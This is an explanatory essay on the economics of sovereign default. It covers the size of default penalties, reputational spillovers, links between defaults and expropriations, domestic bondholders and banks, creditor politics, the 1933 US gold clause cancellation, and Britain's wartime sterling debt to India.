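A government that owes 40% of national income, as poorer countries did at their 1987 peak, and expects a 40% haircut would save 16% of a year's income by defaulting. If the penalty lasts five years on average and the discount factor is 0.95, the yearly penalty L would have to be about 4% of income to deter default.

The table shows how much the measured losses could account for. The first two rows value lost credit as lost insurance. Using the same −1/c utility function as before, a steady income would be worth about 0.25% of income a year to a country whose income typically varies by 5% around its average, and about 1% if it varies by 10%. The third row assumes that a defaulter pays 2 points extra on a debt of 40 for seven years, roughly in line with Cruces and Trebesch's estimates. The fourth uses a common modelling assumption that a defaulter loses 2%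 of its output and has a 10% chance of recovering it each quarter.

| Loss after default | Yearly loss, % of income | Largest saving it could deter, % of a year's income |
|---|---|---|
| No loans for 4.7 years on average, income varies by 5% | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| No loans for 4.7 years on average, income varies by 10% | 1 | 3.8 |
| Interest rate 2 points higher for seven years | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Output 2% lower for two and a half years on average | 2 | 4.4 |
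| Output 5.9% lower for ever | 5.9 | 112 |

Lost credit alone deters very little, as Bolton and colleagues also conclude. Even if income varies by 10% and the higher interest rate is entirely a penalty, the losses in the second, third and fourth rows together could deter a default only if it saved about 13 or less, which is a little below 16.

The last row comes from an earlier draft, Hébert and Schreger's *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (2015), which estimates that an unexpected default would reduce the present value of Argentina's future output growth by between 5.9% and 10.9%. The lower figure is equivalent to an immediate and permanent 5.9% fall in output. A government that expected to lose that much should repay almost any debt it could have run up. The abstracts of the later versions don't repeat this estimate, and it may be too high. But even a loss a fifth as large, if just as permanent,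 would deter a default that saved about 22, which is more than the 16 required.

How much defaulters lose depends mostly on whether a default lowers output for a few years or permanently. Studies disagree about this, and the evidence on credit and trade can't settle it. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009), in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, reviewed the research and found only limited support for explanations based on exclusion from credit markets or on foreign sanctions, and more support for costs that arise inside the defaulting country.

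The saving of 16 may also be too high, because a default is often worth less to the government than it costs creditors. Creditors who wait ten years for 100 lose 68 at a discount rate of 12%, the kind of rate markets demand of a country just after a crisis. A government that could normally borrow at 6% gains only 44 from the same delay. Greece's restructuring in 2012 cost creditors 65% but reduced the government's burden by 60%. Uruguay's in 2003 cost creditors 13% and increased the government's burden by 5%. Benjamin and Wright studied 90 defaults and found that the median country's debt rose by 5% of output between the start of the default and the settlement.

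Argentina refused to settle in 2014 even though the default was probably costing the country more than a settlement would have. It owed about $1.5 billion to the creditors in the lawsuit and about $15 billion to all those who had rejected its earlier offers and might have demanded the same terms. Hébert and Schreger estimate that Argentine companies listed in New York lost about as much as Argentina agreed to pay in 2016. If other listed companies suffered in proportion, the total loss was well above the face value of all the disputed claims. Most of that loss fell on shareholders, many of them foreign, so the government may have given it little weight. A government's own L can therefore be much smaller than its country's.

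## Does a default cost a government trust outside the debt market?

A government that defaults on its bonds still needs people other than its lenders to trust it. A mining company must decide whether to sink a shaft that the government could seize, and an ally must decide whether to count on the government's army. If the default makes them pull back, the government loses investors and allies as well as lenders. Economists call this loss of trust in other dealings a reputational spillover.

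*Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe, 1997; journal version 1998) explains repayment mainly by the trust a government would lose outside the debt market if it defaulted. Cole and Kehoe accept Bulow and Rogoff's argument that a defaulter can save instead of borrowing, and they think sanctions were too rare in the twentieth century to explain repayment. But they argue that earlier economists had studied only partial reputations, in which a government that cheats its bankers loses only the bankers' trust. In their model, a government that looks "sleazy or untrustworthy" to one partner looks that way to all.

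### How one default can end two relationships

In Cole and Kehoe's model, the government deals with bankers and with workers, who do their part first and then rely on the government to leave them their share. The workers could equally be foreign oil companies, or people who open shops and hope the government won't tax away their earnings. Neither the bankers nor the workers know which of two types of government they face. An honest government never breaks contracts because it hates doing so too much, while a normal government breaks them whenever it would gain. Only a normal government would default, so a default on either contract reveals its type to both groups, and neither will deal with it again.

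Suppose a foreign company runs the country's port, and nobody else could run it. Each year the company brings in staff and equipment that cost it 4, and the port earns 6. At the end of the year the government is supposed to pay the company 4 and keep 2. The government also owes D to foreign lenders. All amounts are percentages of national income. If the government defaults on its lenders, the company will leave, so the government may as well keep the company's 4 too. It gains D + 4 now and loses 2 a year from next year on. With a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 38 today, so the government repays its lenders if D is at most 34.

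Savings can replace a loan, but here they wouldn't earn enough to replace the government's income from the port. If D is 30, the government gets 34 by cheating both partners. At an interest rate of about 5.3%, which matches its discount factor, saving that 34 would earn 1.79 a year, less than the 2 it used to get from the port.

A second group of bankers would not have the same effect as the port company. Even if both groups would cut off a defaulter, the government would keep twice as much money by defaulting on both, and it could draw on its savings instead of borrowing from either.

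Cole and Kehoe also apply the model to a defence pact. Suppose two allies each have a 5% chance of being attacked in any year, and help is worth 50 to the victim and costs the helper 10. The pact is worth 0.05 × (50 − 10) = 2 a year to each ally, as much as the port. A government can't save up an ally's military help or buy it from a bank, so it has a reason to pay its bondholders if its ally would take a default as a sign that it might break the pact too.

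### Why the other relationship has to last

In a simpler version of the model, published in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*, Cole and Kehoe distinguish relationships with enduring benefits from those with transient ones, such as building a single space station together. Transient benefits eventually shrink to nothing, and in this version spillovers to a relationship that offers only these can't support any debt.

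For example, suppose everyone knows that the port will silt up in twenty years. In the last year the government would have nothing to lose by keeping the company's 4, so the company won't come. That makes the year before the last one in which the company might come, but the same reasoning applies to that year, and so on back to today. The company therefore never comes, so the government has nothing to lose by defaulting on its lenders.

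This reasoning works only if everyone is certain that the government is normal, and Cole and Kehoe show that even a very small doubt makes it fail. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that the government is honest. Nobody can rule this out while the government keeps all its contracts, but a single default would prove that it isn't honest, and the company would leave at once. The government therefore has a reason to keep its partners unsure. With the port's numbers, their formulas imply that it would pay the company without fail until about eleven years before the port closed. Fear of losing the port would also make it pay lenders up to about 12.6 with twenty years to go, and up to about 26 with forty years to go. So the model works even if no government is honest, as long as the government's partners can't be sure of that.

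Cole and Kehoe's real-world example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10% of exports and revoked the contracts of the foreign oil companies, one of which he eventually nationalised. Capital left the country faster, although lower debt payments should have reduced the government's need to tax or seize other property. Cole and Kehoe interpret this as a sign that García had damaged his reputation for respecting property in general. In 1987 he planned to nationalise the banks and insurance companies, so the investors who left had reason to be afraid. But García broke with the lenders and the oil companies at the same time. An investor who owned a factory in Lima would have learned more from the treatment of the oil companies, and might have left even if the government had paid its bondholders in full.

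The *Quarterly Review* version also has outcomes with no spillover. If the company expects the government to treat port operators well however it treats bankers, the company stays after a default. The government then has no reason to repay its lenders, so nobody lends. The same payoffs can produce either outcome, depending on what the company takes a default to mean.

### Would the port company care about the bondholders?

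Cole and Kehoe suggest that the United States might honour a fishing treaty with Canada that had turned out badly, because breaking it could damage American dealings with Japan over defence. Japan would presumably ask why the United States had broken the treaty. It would learn very little from a fishing dispute about whether American forces would come to its aid, but it would have more to worry about if the United States seemed ready to drop any treaty that became burdensome.

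On this view, a government has several reputations, and its partners can judge each one separately. Before reacting to a default, a partner asks whether the government's motive for defaulting would also affect their own dealings. A government that runs out of dollars in a slump may still have strong reasons to keep its port working. Another may seize foreign oil wells because voters resent foreign ownership, yet have no quarrel with its bondholders. A third may leave a foreign factory alone because it needs the parent company's parts and managers, but that need doesn't protect a lender who has already handed over the money.

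The difference can be large. Suppose the port company thinks there is a 50% chance that the government keeps all its promises, a 40% chance that it would cheat only lenders, and a 10% chance that it would cheat everyone. After a default only the last two possibilities remain, so the company's risk of being cheated rises from 10% to 20%. To cover its costs of 4 on average, it has to ask for 5 instead of 4.44. It would leave only if the risk rose above a third, because it would then have to ask for more than the 6 the port earns. A government that always pays the company would therefore lose 0.56 a year by defaulting on its lenders, which is enough to deter it from defaulting on a debt payment of up to about 10.6. If the company had instead thought that any government that cheats lenders cheats everyone, it would have left after a default.

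Cole and Kehoe accept that some kinds of doubt about a government would produce no spillover, but reply that reputation still supports lending as long as one possible type of government hates breaking either contract. In the example, reputation supports some lending, but less than a third of what the port could protect when the company treated every default as proof of general dishonesty.

Some motives carry over from one relationship to another. The discount factor β is probably the most important, because nearly every arrangement based on trust depends on the government caring about later years. An excusable default suggests only bad luck, but a default by a government that could easily have paid suggests impatience, which should worry the port company and the ally as well.

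### Treaties and foreign credit

In their 2013 survey, Tomz and Wright called it plausible that a default damages a government's reputation outside the debt market, but said few researchers had tried to test this. They named work by Fuentes and Saravia, by Rose and Spiegel, and by themselves.

Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel looked at environmental treaties, which require a government to give something up now for later benefits. *Non-Economic Engagement and International Exchange* (Rose, 2006) gives two reasons why countries that join such treaties should find it easier to borrow. Far-sighted governments are more willing to join, so lenders can take joining as a sign of patience. A government with treaty partners also has more to lose, since a default might harm its relations with them. Rose and Spiegel compared pairs of countries and found support for their theory.

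Only the second reason is a spillover from default. In the first, good behaviour over the environment builds trust in the debt market, which would produce the same pattern even if no treaty partner had ever reacted to a default. Their data also compare many pairs of countries rather than the same pair before and after an event. Neighbours with friendly governments are likely both to sign treaties and to lend to each other, and it is hard to allow for everything that makes two countries friendly. A more direct test would follow defaulters over time to see whether their treaty partners became less cooperative.

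### Do governments that default also seize foreign companies?

If reputation is general, a government that has decided to default should seize foreign companies at the same time, because it has already lost its good name. *Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright, 2008) tests this prediction. In the table's example, a government would save 8 by defaulting and gain 5 by seizing foreign companies. Keeping both kinds of promise would bring it 12 in later benefits. Keeping only one kind would bring 2 if reputation is general and 6 if reputations are separate.

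| What the government does | Total gain if reputation is general | Total gain if reputations are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both promises | 12 | 12 |
| Defaults only | 8 + 2 = 10 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Seizes companies only | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 6 = 11 |
| Does both | 13 | 13 |

This government does both if it has a general reputation, but if its reputations are separate, it defaults and leaves the companies alone. Tomz and Wright got similar results when they simulated a fuller model in which keeping both promises was also worth six times as much as keeping one. Defaults and expropriations almost always coincided.

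They then collected data on both from 1929 to 2004. They counted defaults on private foreign lenders, and they defined expropriation broadly to include forced sales and contract changes, even when the government paid compensation. The two came in alternating waves, with defaults most common in the 1930s and 1980s and expropriations peaking in the 1970s.

Over the whole period, however, the same countries tended to do both:

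| Number of countries, 1929–2004 | Never expropriated | Expropriated |
|---|---|---|
| Never defaulted | 53 | 14 |
| Defaulted | 35 | 60 |

Of the countries that defaulted, 63% also expropriated foreign investors, compared with 21% of those that never defaulted. Tomz and Wright calculate that a link this strong would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Some of the link probably reflects how long countries have existed, because several of the 53 that did neither, such as Armenia and Slovakia, became independent only in the 1990s and had little time to do either.

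Eden, Kraay and Qian, in *Sovereign defaults and expropriations* (2012), found the same pattern in developing countries since the 1970s. Defaults and expropriations tended to happen in the same countries in the long run but were uncorrelated in the short run. They also seem to have had different causes. Defaults were more likely when debt had grown quickly and the economy was growing slowly. Expropriations were less likely under right-wing governments, and there was little evidence of an association with recent defaults.

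The timing fits poorly with Cole and Kehoe's argument, and Tomz and Wright think it may mean that reputations are fairly separate. But they also say governments may simply have taken whatever there was most of, since foreign companies made up a larger share of foreign-owned assets in developing countries in the 1970s and loans a larger share in the 1980s. A government in a debt crisis may also leave foreign companies alone because it needs help from the International Monetary Fund, where those companies' home governments have votes. And if lenders excuse a default that comes in a slump, the government still has a good reputation to protect and no reason to seize foreign companies too.

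These tests also look at what governments did, but whether distrust spreads beyond the debt market depends on what their partners believed. A company might cancel a new mine after a default even if the government would never have interfered with it. Hébert and Schreger's finding that default risk hurt foreign-owned Argentine companies especially badly comes closer to measuring beliefs, but it rests on only nine firms.

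A default is probably a real warning to investors, but mainly to those who commit money for a long time. Defaulters have expropriated three times as often as other countries, which should matter to a company planning a mine that will take thirty years to pay for itself, but much less to a trader who will be paid in six months. It is less clear whether allies and treaty partners react at all, because the expropriation studies don't cover them and Rose and Spiegel's comparison doesn't follow them through a default.

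Spillovers can therefore add a great deal to L in theory, but only through partners who have something the debtor can't replace. Those partners must also see the default and take it as a sign of how the debtor will treat them.

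## Do governments pay because their own citizens and banks hold the debt?

A country's own banks, pension funds and savers often hold many of its government's bonds. Foreigners can sell their bonds to these domestic investors on the secondary market, where people trade bonds that have already been issued. Broner, Martin and Ventura (2010), in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets*, argue that this market can get foreign lenders their money back even if they cannot punish a default.

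### How foreigners recover their money by selling

Suppose every citizen of a country has an income of 100, and the government owes foreigners 20 per citizen. The government cares only about its citizens, and it waits until the day the bonds fall due to decide whether to pay. If foreigners still hold the bonds on that day, it will default.

If foreigners know that the government will repay only its own citizens, they will sell their bonds before it defaults, at any price. A citizen who buys a bond with a face value of 1 for 0.30 expects to make 0.70 when the government repays it. Other citizens expect the same, so they outbid one another until the price reaches 1. The foreigners have then been paid in full, and citizens hold all the bonds.

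A default would no longer save the country anything, because the 20 per citizen has already gone abroad. Suppose half the citizens bought all the bonds, for 40 each. If the government taxes everyone 20 and pays the bondholders, every citizen ends up with 80. If it defaults, the buyers have 60 and the others have 100. The average is 80 either way, but a government that cares equally about all its citizens would rather pay than make half of them poorer to enrich the rest.

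The citizens would have been better off if nobody had bought the bonds, because the government would have defaulted and everyone would have kept 100. But each of them gains by buying while the others hold back. Broner and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off together. The country still benefited from the market earlier, because foreigners would not have lent without it.

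In this example the government knows exactly which bondholders are foreign. They escape the default only because they sell before it decides.

This explanation depends on citizens expecting the government to pay them. If they expected it to default on everyone, nobody would buy the bonds and foreigners would never have lent. Broner and colleagues show that this outcome disappears if the government slightly prefers to keep its promises when it has nothing to gain by breaking them, and if nobody's behaviour depends on past defaults.

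### What the bonds sell for when buyers are scarce

Foreigners recover less if few citizens can buy the debt, or if citizens act together. The table applies Broner and colleagues' formulas to the same debt of 20 per citizen.

| Who can buy the bonds | Price of a bond with face value 1 |
|---|---|
| All citizens, each acting alone | 1.00 |
| One citizen in ten, each acting alone | 0.50 |
| A national bank acting for 95% of citizens, and the rest acting alone | 0.50 |
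| A national bank acting for everyone | 0 |
| Nobody, because the government has closed the market | 0 |

In the second row, the buyers have only 10 per citizen of the whole population to spend on bonds worth 20. In the third row, the citizens acting alone have only 5, so they would pay 0.25 if they were the only buyers. The bank also buys because it can get bonds at a discount and collect the face value, but it buys only half of them to avoid pushing the price higher. In the fourth row, the bank buys nothing because any money it spent would leave the country.

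Governments can close the market by forbidding citizens to send money abroad. But a government that can't tell payments for bonds from payments for imports has to block both, and a country that buys much of its food abroad may lose more by blocking imports than it saves by defaulting. Broner and colleagues suggest that these controls could help explain why trade falls after a default, even with countries that lent nothing.

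### When a government pays everyone to protect some

A government can also try to default before foreigners have sold their bonds. To do this, it has to announce that it will pay nobody, which hurts any citizens who already own bonds. If it announced that it would pay only its citizens, foreigners would sell their bonds to citizens at face value.

Suppose half the citizens are workers who earn 150, and the other half are pensioners who have 50 and government bonds worth 30. The government again owes foreigners 20 per citizen, and it can repay all its debts by taxing each worker 70. The last column of the table shows the steady income for everyone that the government would consider equally good, using the same −1/c utility function as before.

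| What the government does | Workers have | Pensioners have | Equally good income for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everyone | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Pays nobody | 150 | 50 | 75 |
| Pays only the pensioners | 120 | 80 | 96 |

If this government has to treat all bondholders alike, it repays foreigners because defaulting on them would also hurt its pensioners. It would default if the pensioners depended less on their bonds. Suppose workers earned 130 and pensioners had 70 plus bonds worth only 10. Defaulting on all the bonds would then be as good as everyone having an income of 91, compared with 80 if the government repaid all bondholders.

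The third row is the government's best choice, but it works only if the government can stop foreigners from selling their bonds to citizens. The government could get the same result by defaulting on everyone and then giving each pensioner 30. The argument is therefore probably weakest when the domestic holders are people the government already sends a cheque every month. The government would find it harder to compensate savers whose holdings it doesn't know, or banks that all need rescuing in the same week.

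Bonds with many years to run also make an early default harder, because foreigners can sell them long before the government has to decide whether to pay.

### Do foreigners really escape this way?

Broner and colleagues cite several studies that fit their theory. Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer found that, overall, governments did not seem to treat foreign creditors differently from domestic ones in recent defaults. Foreigners took larger haircuts in only two cases. One was Ukraine, whose government had imposed severe capital controls. Tomz found that governments which had borrowed through both bonds and bank loans defaulted much more often on the loans, which were harder to resell. But a government can renegotiate more easily with a few banks than with thousands of bondholders, which could also explain Tomz's finding.

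Investors trade more in emerging markets during crises, as the theory predicts, although trading also becomes more expensive. But this evidence comes from stock markets. Broner and colleagues accept that a better test would need detailed data on buyers' and sellers' nationalities, which nobody has.

Foreigners holding troubled debt also sell it to other foreigners. The Dart family bought $1.4 billion of Brazil's defaulted debt at large discounts and rejected a 1993 exchange that all the other creditors accepted. According to Panizza and colleagues, Brazil settled in 1996 by giving them $52 million in bonds and $25 million in cash for unpaid interest. The secondary market had moved the debt to a creditor willing to sue, without involving Brazil's own citizens.

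Resale also cannot explain why banks lent so much to developing countries in the 1970s, because they lent through syndicated loans that were hard to resell.

### What a default does to the country's banks

A default can do much more damage when the domestic holders are banks. Russia's banks had invested heavily in government bonds before the 1998 default, and their losses, together with the fall of the rouble, set off a financial collapse. Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi (2014) argue in *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions* that governments often repay their debts to avoid such a collapse.

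In their model, banks hold government bonds as a store of money for later lending. A default keeps some money from going abroad, but it also takes money from the banks when they could have put it to good use. How much lending falls depends on how much the banks have borrowed. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, including 12 of government bonds, and owes 92 to depositors and other lenders, which leaves 8 of owners' capital. A 40% haircut on the bonds costs the bank 4.8 and reduces its capital to 3.2. If its lenders insist on the same ratio of capital to assets as before, the bank can support assets of only 40. A bank with the same assets but capital of 16 would be left with 11.2, enough to support assets of 70.

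Banks can borrow more where courts protect their creditors, so Gennaioli and colleagues predict that government defaults do more harm in countries with good courts. Even if those courts have no power over the government, they help banks grow, which gives the government more to lose by defaulting.

Default also saves a country less when some of the debt is held at home. Suppose a haircut would save the country 16% of a year's income if foreigners held all the debt. If domestic banks hold half, the country saves only 8%, because its banks lose the other 8%.

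Gennaioli and colleagues studied 110 defaults in 81 countries between 1980 and 2005. Private credit grew by an average of 2.39% of national output in years without a default, but by only 0.32% in the year after one. After a default, credit grew by 1.25% where banks held few government bonds and fell by 0.41% where they held many.

A failing banking system could have caused both the default and the shortage of credit. Of the 110 defaults, 30 followed a banking crisis that had begun within the previous three years or was still going on. Another 44 came before a banking crisis or in the same year as one, and 36 had no associated banking crisis. Gennaioli and colleagues therefore controlled for earlier banking crises, the state of the economy and how likely investors had thought a default was. Default still reduced private credit by an estimated 2.5% of output. Credit also fell further where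 banks held more bonds, but this result was only marginally significant.

This is reasonably good evidence that defaults reduce lending, although controls cannot capture everything a government and its bankers knew beforehand. It is harder to say how much the lost lending reduces output, which is what matters for L. Gennaioli and colleagues also find that governments are less likely to default when banks and other financial institutions hold more of their debt. That fits their argument, but banks may also prefer to buy bonds from governments they already trust.

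In one sample, banks held an average of 11.8% of their assets in government bonds in 2001–2003. The share was 50.8% in Turkey and 2.9% in the United States. Banks often held more bonds than regulations required, so they seem to have bought at least some by choice. But a government can also press its banks to buy more in a crisis. This would make a default more damaging, which might reassure foreign lenders, but it would also worsen the banking collapse if the government defaulted anyway.

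### Creditors with political power

Bondholders may also have enough political power to prevent a default, whether or not the government cares about them. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended payments to the bankers who had lent to him, and they couldn't make him resume. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer tax or borrow without the consent of parliament, where many of the government's creditors had seats or allies. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that this made the government's promises to repay believable. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, mostly to pay for a war with France.

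The main criticism of this account is that lenders took a long time to be convinced. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that interest rates on the debt stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, rising and falling with Britain's wars. David Stasavage found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs controlled parliament. The Whigs were close to its creditors, while many of their Tory rivals were landowners who paid the taxes that serviced the debt. If Stasavage is right, a constitution that limits the ruler reassures lenders only if their allies control parliament.

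In modern democracies most voters hold few government bonds, and many would gain if money for bondholders went to schools instead. Jerome Roos argues in *Why Not Default?* (2019) that their governments usually pay anyway partly because they depend on constant borrowing. In a crisis, the politicians and officials whom lenders trust can get credit on better terms than their rivals, so governments come to rely on them. Bankers and wealthy citizens, who would lose heavily from a default, also support them. A government may therefore keep paying when a default would be better for most of its citizens, because the people who would suffer from one are making the decision. This is hard to test, since the same officials would also favour payment if they correctly believed that a default would be a disaster.

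Voters seem to punish governments that default. *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default* (Eberhardt, 2021) cites a study by Borensztein and Panizza of 19 defaults between 1980 and 2003. The ruling parties lost votes at the next election in all but one case, and in the median case they lost about half their vote share. But most of these governments had probably also presided over a slump, and voters may have cared more about their jobs than about the default. Tomz doubts that voters understand debt contracts well enough to punish a breach, or that they always want the government to pay.

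### Why two comparisons reach different verdicts

Panizza and colleagues favour explanations based on costs inside the defaulting country. Eberhardt tested four explanations against one another and found the strongest support for reputation and international spillovers. He found weaker evidence for domestic politics, and his measures of punishment had no clear effect.

Eberhardt uses "spillovers" to mean events in other countries that make a government more likely to default, not the loss of trust that Cole and Kehoe described. A banking crisis in New York may cut off loans to Latin America and reduce demand for its exports, so that governments there run out of money. Or a government may choose to default when others do, because creditors negotiating with several countries at once may settle for less. Eberhardt's test can't separate these two effects.

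His main estimates cover 141 debt crises in 102 developing countries between 1970 and 2015. In an average year, a country had about a 6% chance of entering a crisis. In the simplest version of the test, a one-standard-deviation increase in defaults elsewhere raised that chance by about 2.9 percentage points. A similar increase in the share of years since 1950 that a country had spent in default lowered it by about 4.8 points. Eberhardt takes this as a sign that a bad reputation disciplines governments. But he compares each country with its own average over time, and a country's record is always cleanest just before its first default. This could make a good record appear to raise the risk of a crisis even if reputation had no effect.

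The two verdicts differ partly because Panizza and colleagues ask what makes lending to governments possible at all, while Eberhardt asks what predicts the year in which a crisis starts. If default would wreck the local banks in every country, fear of that could explain why governments nearly always pay, but it wouldn't help predict which of them will default next year. A global credit crunch might predict defaults very well without explaining why governments pay in normal times.

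Eberhardt also measures politics by how democratic a country is and how long its system of government has lasted. His main test doesn't include how much of the debt domestic banks hold, or whether bondholders have seats in parliament. If the banks in a democracy and a dictatorship both hold a lot of government bonds, the two governments have the same reason to avoid default, but his measure would treat them as different.

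He also counts unusually large loans from the International Monetary Fund as debt crises. These loans make up 113 of the 174 events in his full data, and a government that gets one may never miss a payment to its bondholders. So his results help predict financial trouble but are weak evidence against the view that governments pay to avoid harm at home.

The harm a default does at home probably explains more of why governments repay than the other proposed reasons do, but it doesn't always protect foreign creditors. A government that can sort its creditors by nationality, as Germany did in the 1930s, could pay only its own citizens. Domestic holders therefore give a government a reason to pay foreigners only if it cares about those holders or depends on them, and cannot or will not separate them from foreign holders.

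## What happens when the debtor is stronger than all its creditors?

Creditors have used warships, seizures and trade threats against weaker debtors, but can rarely use them against a great power. Gill reports in *Rethinking sovereign default* that economic and military sanctions are likely to work only on small and medium-sized states. The behaviour of the strongest debtors is therefore a good test of whether governments would pay without being forced.

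### The American gold clause

Investors who bought long-term US government bonds from 1917 onwards were entitled to payment in gold coin at a fixed rate of $20.67 an ounce. In April 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to sell their gold to the government at that price. On 5 June Congress cancelled the gold clauses in all debts, public and private, and in January 1934 Roosevelt raised the price of gold to $35. Bondholders still got the same number of dollars, but those dollars were worth 41% less in gold.

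Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin (2015), in *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933*, put the debts with gold clauses at $120 billion, nearly twice the country's national income. The government owed about $20 billion of this. Roosevelt wanted a cheaper dollar to raise farm prices, but if the gold clauses had stayed in force, debtors bound by them would have owed $1.69 for each dollar borrowed. The official reason, given in the preamble to the U.S. Congress's *To assure uniform value to the coins and currencies* (1933), was that gold clauses obstructed Congress's power to regulate the value of money.

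John Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty Bond, sold to pay for the First World War. When the Treasury called it in for repayment in 1934, he asked for $16,931.25, the value of the promised gold in devalued dollars. The Treasury offered $10,000, and he sued.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes agreed with Perry that the promise was binding. Congress could cancel the gold clauses in private contracts, he wrote, but not in its own bonds. But he ruled that Perry could recover nothing, because he hadn't shown any loss. If the Treasury had given Perry gold coins, he could not have exported them or sold them freely at home, since the government had lawfully forbidden both. He could have used the coins only as money, and the Treasury had already offered him that amount. The government's lawyers also argued that a dollar bought far more in 1934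 than when the government borrowed it.

So the government had broken a binding promise and owed nothing for it, because its own rules on gold had reduced the damage to zero. Justice Harlan Stone, one of the five in the majority, wrote that the government had "rendered itself immune from liability for its action". He saw no point in telling Perry that his right was inviolable while denying him any remedy. Justice James McReynolds, writing for the four dissenters, called the measures a repudiation of national obligations.

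Another bondholder might still have proved a loss, so in June 1935 President Roosevelt asked Congress to stop such lawsuits. His *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds* (1935) described permission to sue the government as "an act of grace" that Congress could withdraw. The Senate agreed by 53 votes to 24, according to Voteview's *74th Congress > Senate > Vote 109*. *Authorizing exchange of coins and currencies and immediate payment of gold-clause securities* (U.S. Congress, 1935) barred new suits for more than face value after 1 January 1936.

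Investors hardly reacted when Congress cancelled the gold clauses. They bid for 5.2 times as much debt as the Treasury offered in the three years before, and 5.9 times as much in the three years after. Edwards and colleagues found no significant change after allowing for the size and type of each issue. When the Treasury offered to exchange maturing gold bonds for bonds without the clause, investors exchanged more than 80% of them. The old gold bonds yielded on average only about 0.04 percentage points less than comparable new ones, so investors charged very little for the missing clause. On $20 billion of debt, that difference would cost the Treasury about $8 million a year, whereas honouring the clauses would have added nearly $14 billion to what it owed.

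The comparison can't show what the Treasury would have paid to borrow if it had kept its promise. Some investors probably did lose confidence, because they rushed to buy British, French and Swiss dollar bonds, pushing their yields close to zero. But Edwards and colleagues think many investors may have excused a default during the Depression, or may have looked only at the number of dollars they received. Most were Americans, and no other borrower at home could offer them a gold clause, because Congress had outlawed such clauses.

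### How to avoid a debt without missing a payment

Economists usually treat sovereignty as protection against lawsuits. Gelpern and Panizza (2022), in *Enough Potential Repudiation*, point out that it also gives a government authority. A government licenses banks, regulates investment funds and makes the rules for the market in which its own debt trades. It can use this authority to raise money when it is short, or to reduce what its debt is worth. The table shows four ways it can reduce the value of a debt of 100.

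| Method | Example | Creditors' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | A ten-year bond pays 2% interest, and prices rise by 5% a year when lenders expected none | 36% |
| Taxation | A new tax takes 30% of the interest on a ten-year bond that pays 5% | 12% |
| Redefining the currency | The price of gold goes from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, and a gold debt becomes payable in dollars | 41% in gold |
| Forced conversion | A bond about to fall due becomes a twenty-year bond paying 2%, when the market rate is 5% | 37% |

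Three of these losses are close to the average haircut in an open default, even though the debtor has made every payment the law now requires.

The United States inflated away part of its debt after the Second World War. Its central bank, the Federal Reserve, held the yield on long-term government bonds at 2.5% or less. Consumer prices rose by about a third between 1945 and 1948, so money earning 2.5% lost about a fifth of its purchasing power. Creditors can ask for bonds whose payments rise with prices, but the debtor usually compiles the price index. From 2007 Argentina's government reported inflation far below independent estimates, which reduced what it paid on its inflation-linked bonds.

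A government can use a tax to target particular creditors. In 2024 Stephen Miran, who soon afterwards became chairman of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, suggested that the United States could withhold some of the interest it owes foreign governments on its bonds, as a fee for holding them.

These methods work best on people who have already lent. New lenders who expect inflation demand higher interest, and Gelpern and Panizza cite research showing that governments with little credibility on inflation often borrow in foreign currencies, which they can't print. A rich country can also give up some of its authority, as Greece did when it adopted the euro and began borrowing in a currency it didn't control. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, whom Gelpern and Panizza discuss, describes a hierarchy of debtors. Governments may have identical contracts and legal immunities, but those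 at the top can nearly always raise money, while those further down have to pay because nobody would rescue them.

### Britain's wartime debt to India

Britain ran up its largest wartime debt of this kind to a country it ruled. Under a 1940 agreement, it credited India with sterling in London to pay for military supplies from India and for Indian troops raised to serve abroad. India could spend only part of this money during the war. Abreu, in *India as a creditor*, reports that India's sterling balances peaked at £1,321 million at the end of 1945. By then India had used about £300 million to buy back its own debts to British investors, partly through compulsory purchases, which the British press criticised as a breach of contract. This was a good use of the money, because those debts cost India around 3% a year and its sterling balances earned little more than 0.5%.

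Winston Churchill, the prime minister, objected to owing India hundreds of millions of pounds for defending it. He wanted to reserve a counterclaim for the cost of protecting India from Japan, and this counterclaim could have cancelled much of the debt. The economist John Maynard Keynes, then advising the Treasury, also looked for ways to reduce the debt, such as making India pay more of the war's cost. In 1942 the British could have added £27 million a year to India's contribution, plus a single sum of £29 million. The Treasury turned this down because accepting would have meant dropping the larger claim. Abreu estimates that the decision cost Britain £100 million.

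Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, opposed the counterclaim. If you are taking a taxi to catch a train on which your life depends, he wrote, you may have to cheat the driver at the end, but it is foolish to tell him so halfway. The Government of India added that the country was poor and that much of the debt came from ordinary trade. The two countries had also spent similar amounts on defence by 1947, £1,380 million for Britain and £1,430 million for India, which weakened Churchill's case.

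Britain never succeeded with its counterclaim, but it decided how quickly India could spend the money. Hansard (1949), the record of debates in the British parliament, puts the sterling assets of India, including what became Pakistan, at £1,160 million in August 1947. Hansard's *India sterling balances* gives the terms of the next settlement, in 1948. The two new countries paid £100 million for military stores and other property Britain had left behind, and £176.25 million for annuities to cover pensions they owed in sterling. Together these payments took nearly a quarter of the total. For three years India could draw at most £80 million more from its blocked account, and most of the money still earned half a percent interest.

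By the early 1950s the two governments had agreed a timetable for releasing the rest, and India had promised to keep a large reserve in London. Abreu concludes that the balances lost a significant part of their purchasing power in the meantime. At 4% inflation and 0.5% interest, a balance loses about a quarter of its value in eight years. In 1949 Britain also devalued the pound by 30% against the dollar, so the balances India hadn't yet spent bought fewer American machines.

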